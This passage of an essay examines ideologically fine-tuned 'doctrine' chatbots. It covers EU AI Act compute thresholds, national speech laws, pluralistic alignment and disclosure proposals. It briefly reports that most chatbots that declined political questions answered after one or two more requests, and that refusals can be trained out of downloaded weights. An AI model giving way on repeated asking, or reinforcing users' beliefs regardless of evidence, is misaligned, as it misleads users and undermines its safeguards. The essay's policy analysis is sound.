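Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B, which has about 8 billion weights, on about 36 trillion tokens. The original training therefore took about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, and the threshold is a third of that. The personal run priced earlier used 4.24 million tokens.

| Training | Operations |
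|---|---|
| Original training of Qwen3-8B | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Threshold for modifying it | 5.8 × 10²³ |
| Fallback threshold, if the original figure is unknown | 3.3 × 10²² |
| One pass over 100 million pages with a 12-billion-weight model | 3.6 × 10²¹ |
| A personal LoRA run on Qwen3-8B | 2.0 × 10¹⁷ |

The threshold is almost three million times the compute estimated for the personal run. The actual amount is even lower, because LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and so skips some of the calculations. To reach the threshold, a hobbyist would have to train on 12 trillion tokens, which would cost about $5.3 million at Tinker's price.

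Builders often can't find out how much computing went into the original model, so the Commission provides a fallback threshold. It is a third of 10²³ operations for most models and a third of 10²⁵ for the most powerful ones, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk. Training on even the largest dataset that Adams's nonprofit describes would stay below the lower threshold unless he made about ten passes over it.

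Crossing the threshold wouldn't stop a doctrine model, because none of a new provider's duties requires the model's answers to be true. The duties cover only the modification, and mostly involve documenting it, summarising the training data and having a copyright policy. The amount of computing is also a poor guide to how far a model's opinions have moved. Graham and colleagues changed GPT-4.1's politics with a small fraction of the tokens used in even the personal run. A threshold low enough to cover their training would also cover businesses that train a model on their customer emails.

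Other parts of the Act matter more to someone who publishes a chatbot. People must be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI, although the builder doesn't have to disclose the chatbot's doctrine. The Act bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. It also classes systems meant to influence how people vote as high-risk, which could bring a party's campaign chatbot under stricter rules that the EU is phasing in. Someone who uses a model only for private, non-professional purposes is exempt from the Act's duties for people who deploy AI.

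Countries also differ on which beliefs it is legal to express. Holocaust denial is a crime in Germany and France but legal in the United States, so Gab can run Arya there, while a German company that published a chatbot with Arya's leaked instructions would risk prosecution. China's 2023 rules go further and require generative AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", which rules out many beliefs that a chatbot could legally express elsewhere.

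In the United States, the First Amendment would make it hard for the government to ban a model because of its opinions. A 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires "ideological neutrality" only of models that federal agencies buy. Consumer law still applies to sellers, so if a company's chatbot recommended the company's own supplement as a cure for cancer, regulators could treat that as false advertising.

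### Who should shape a model

The rules permit most doctrine models, which leaves the question of whether communities should build them. Thinking Machines, which earns money when people customise models, argues that knowledge of what AI should do "lives with the people doing the work", so those people should be able to shape their models directly. Every model, including the company's own, carries its trainers' assumptions, and open weights let other people examine and revise them. The company also warns that without strong open models, expertise in training could become concentrated in a few laboratories.

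*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three forms of pluralistic alignment, which means designing AI to serve people with different values. The model could present the range of reasonable answers, take on a particular perspective when asked, or give answers that match how opinions are spread across a population. Sorensen and colleagues argue that standard post-training may reduce the variety of views in a model's answers. That seems plausible when a few dozen contractors, like the 40 who ranked answers for InstructGPT, stand in for all of a model's users.

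Rozado and Petri see a danger in models that succeed in reinforcing their users' beliefs. Rozado built RightWingGPT partly to warn that companies would have commercial reasons to sell each political camp an AI that reinforces its beliefs. He wanted widely used systems to stay mostly neutral on questions that evidence can't settle. Petri accepts that mainstream models reflect mainstream data and that conservative ideas deserve a hearing. But in Christian Daily International he objects to an instrument "tuned to your tribe before you type a word". He writes that he needs something that helps him find out when he is wrong, and that people used to call this education or discipleship.

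Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* also opposes building counter-models, arguing that they would further divide an already polarised public. The researchers gave two political quizzes to seven chatbots. Gab's Arya gave conservative answers to almost every question, but its answers varied on 42.5% of the questions when the researchers asked each one three times. It also garbled the answer options, writing "agreeStrongly", for example. The researchers attribute Arya's politics to fine-tuning, although quiz answers can't distinguish the effect of fine-tuning from that of the system prompt. A community that builds its own model may therefore get one that shares its politics but works badly, though Arya is only one example.

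The two sides are partly talking about different things. A community has a good claim to decide the values a chatbot expresses on its behalf, the tone it takes and the customs it respects. A synagogue, for example, knows better than a technology company how its members want to hear about mourning. But a community has no similar authority over factual questions, such as whether insulin keeps diabetics alive. The argument for community-shaped models therefore seems strong for values and weak for facts. Most creeds combine the two, though, so both end up in the same training data, and no current training method reliably separates them.

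Brookings accepts that true neutrality is impossible, because training data contains biases and even a moderate position is political. A dissenting group can reasonably complain if the only models on offer present a few companies' assumptions as the neutral starting point. Petri's mirror could leave a user's mistakes uncorrected, and so could a mainstream model whose answers never challenge the assumptions built into it.

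### Labels, several views and bounds

Some proposals would allow doctrine models but limit the harm they do, and the simplest of these is disclosure. Stanford researchers cited by Brookings suggest that companies label biased answers as non-neutral. A label on a doctrine model could state who trained it, on what data and why. Thinking Machines' use policy already requires people who build public products on the company's weights to disclose "known material limitations or risks", and training a model to take one side arguably counts as a limitation.

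A label would be cheap and wouldn't restrict anyone's speech, but it might not change many minds. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, people who recognised a chatbot's bias seemed to shift their views about as much as people who didn't. Someone who posts a screenshot as proof can also crop the label out. And someone has to decide what the label should say. Truth Social's search tool looks conservative based on its owner and sources, but it scored as left-leaning in both of Brookings' quizzes, and no shared standard for measuring political bias exists to settle such cases.

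A second idea is for models to give several views. This would suit Petri, and there is some evidence for it, since Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot brought opposing sides closer together partly by mentioning objections. In *Modular Pluralism*, Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) trained small models on text from different communities and had a larger general model draw on the small models' comments when it wrote an answer. A doctrine model used this way would be one source among several instead of the final authority. But someone must still choose which communities to include. Presenting two sides would also mislead people about the measles vaccine, where the evidence supports only one. And a group that built its model to escape mainstream views has little reason to add them back.

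Brookings also considers having models decline political questions, but in its own tests, most of the chatbots that declined answered after one or two more requests. Refusing would also defeat the purpose of a doctrine model.

*The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models to individuals* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) proposes setting limits in layers. Governments would prohibit some outputs for everyone, such as illegal ones. Companies and other organisations could add restrictions, and users could adjust the model as they liked within those bounds. For example, a Catholic could have a Catholic chatbot but couldn't remove its refusal to help with a bombing. Kirk and colleagues expect personalisation to give people more autonomy and make models more useful to minorities, but warn of polarisation, dependence and loss of privacy.

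This proposal fits hosted services well, and existing rules resemble it. The hardest question is how to classify false but lawful claims. If governments decide, a hostile one could use that power against a minority religion or an opposition party. If companies decide, the power would rest with the few laboratories that Thinking Machines worries about. If users decide, the faith-healing group could remove the correction about insulin.

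Layered bounds also work only if someone can enforce them. Someone who builds on downloaded weights takes over the company's role and can train away the refusals. Lawmakers could instead place duties on people who offer a chatbot to the public, whatever model it runs on. They could require any chatbot that gives medical advice to tell users not to stop a prescribed medicine without seeing a doctor, much as they require warnings on drug packaging. At least in countries where such a rule survived a free-speech challenge, it would cover Enoch's website and the companies that sell phones with Enoch installed, but not a man who trains a model at home and asks it whether he still needs his insulin.
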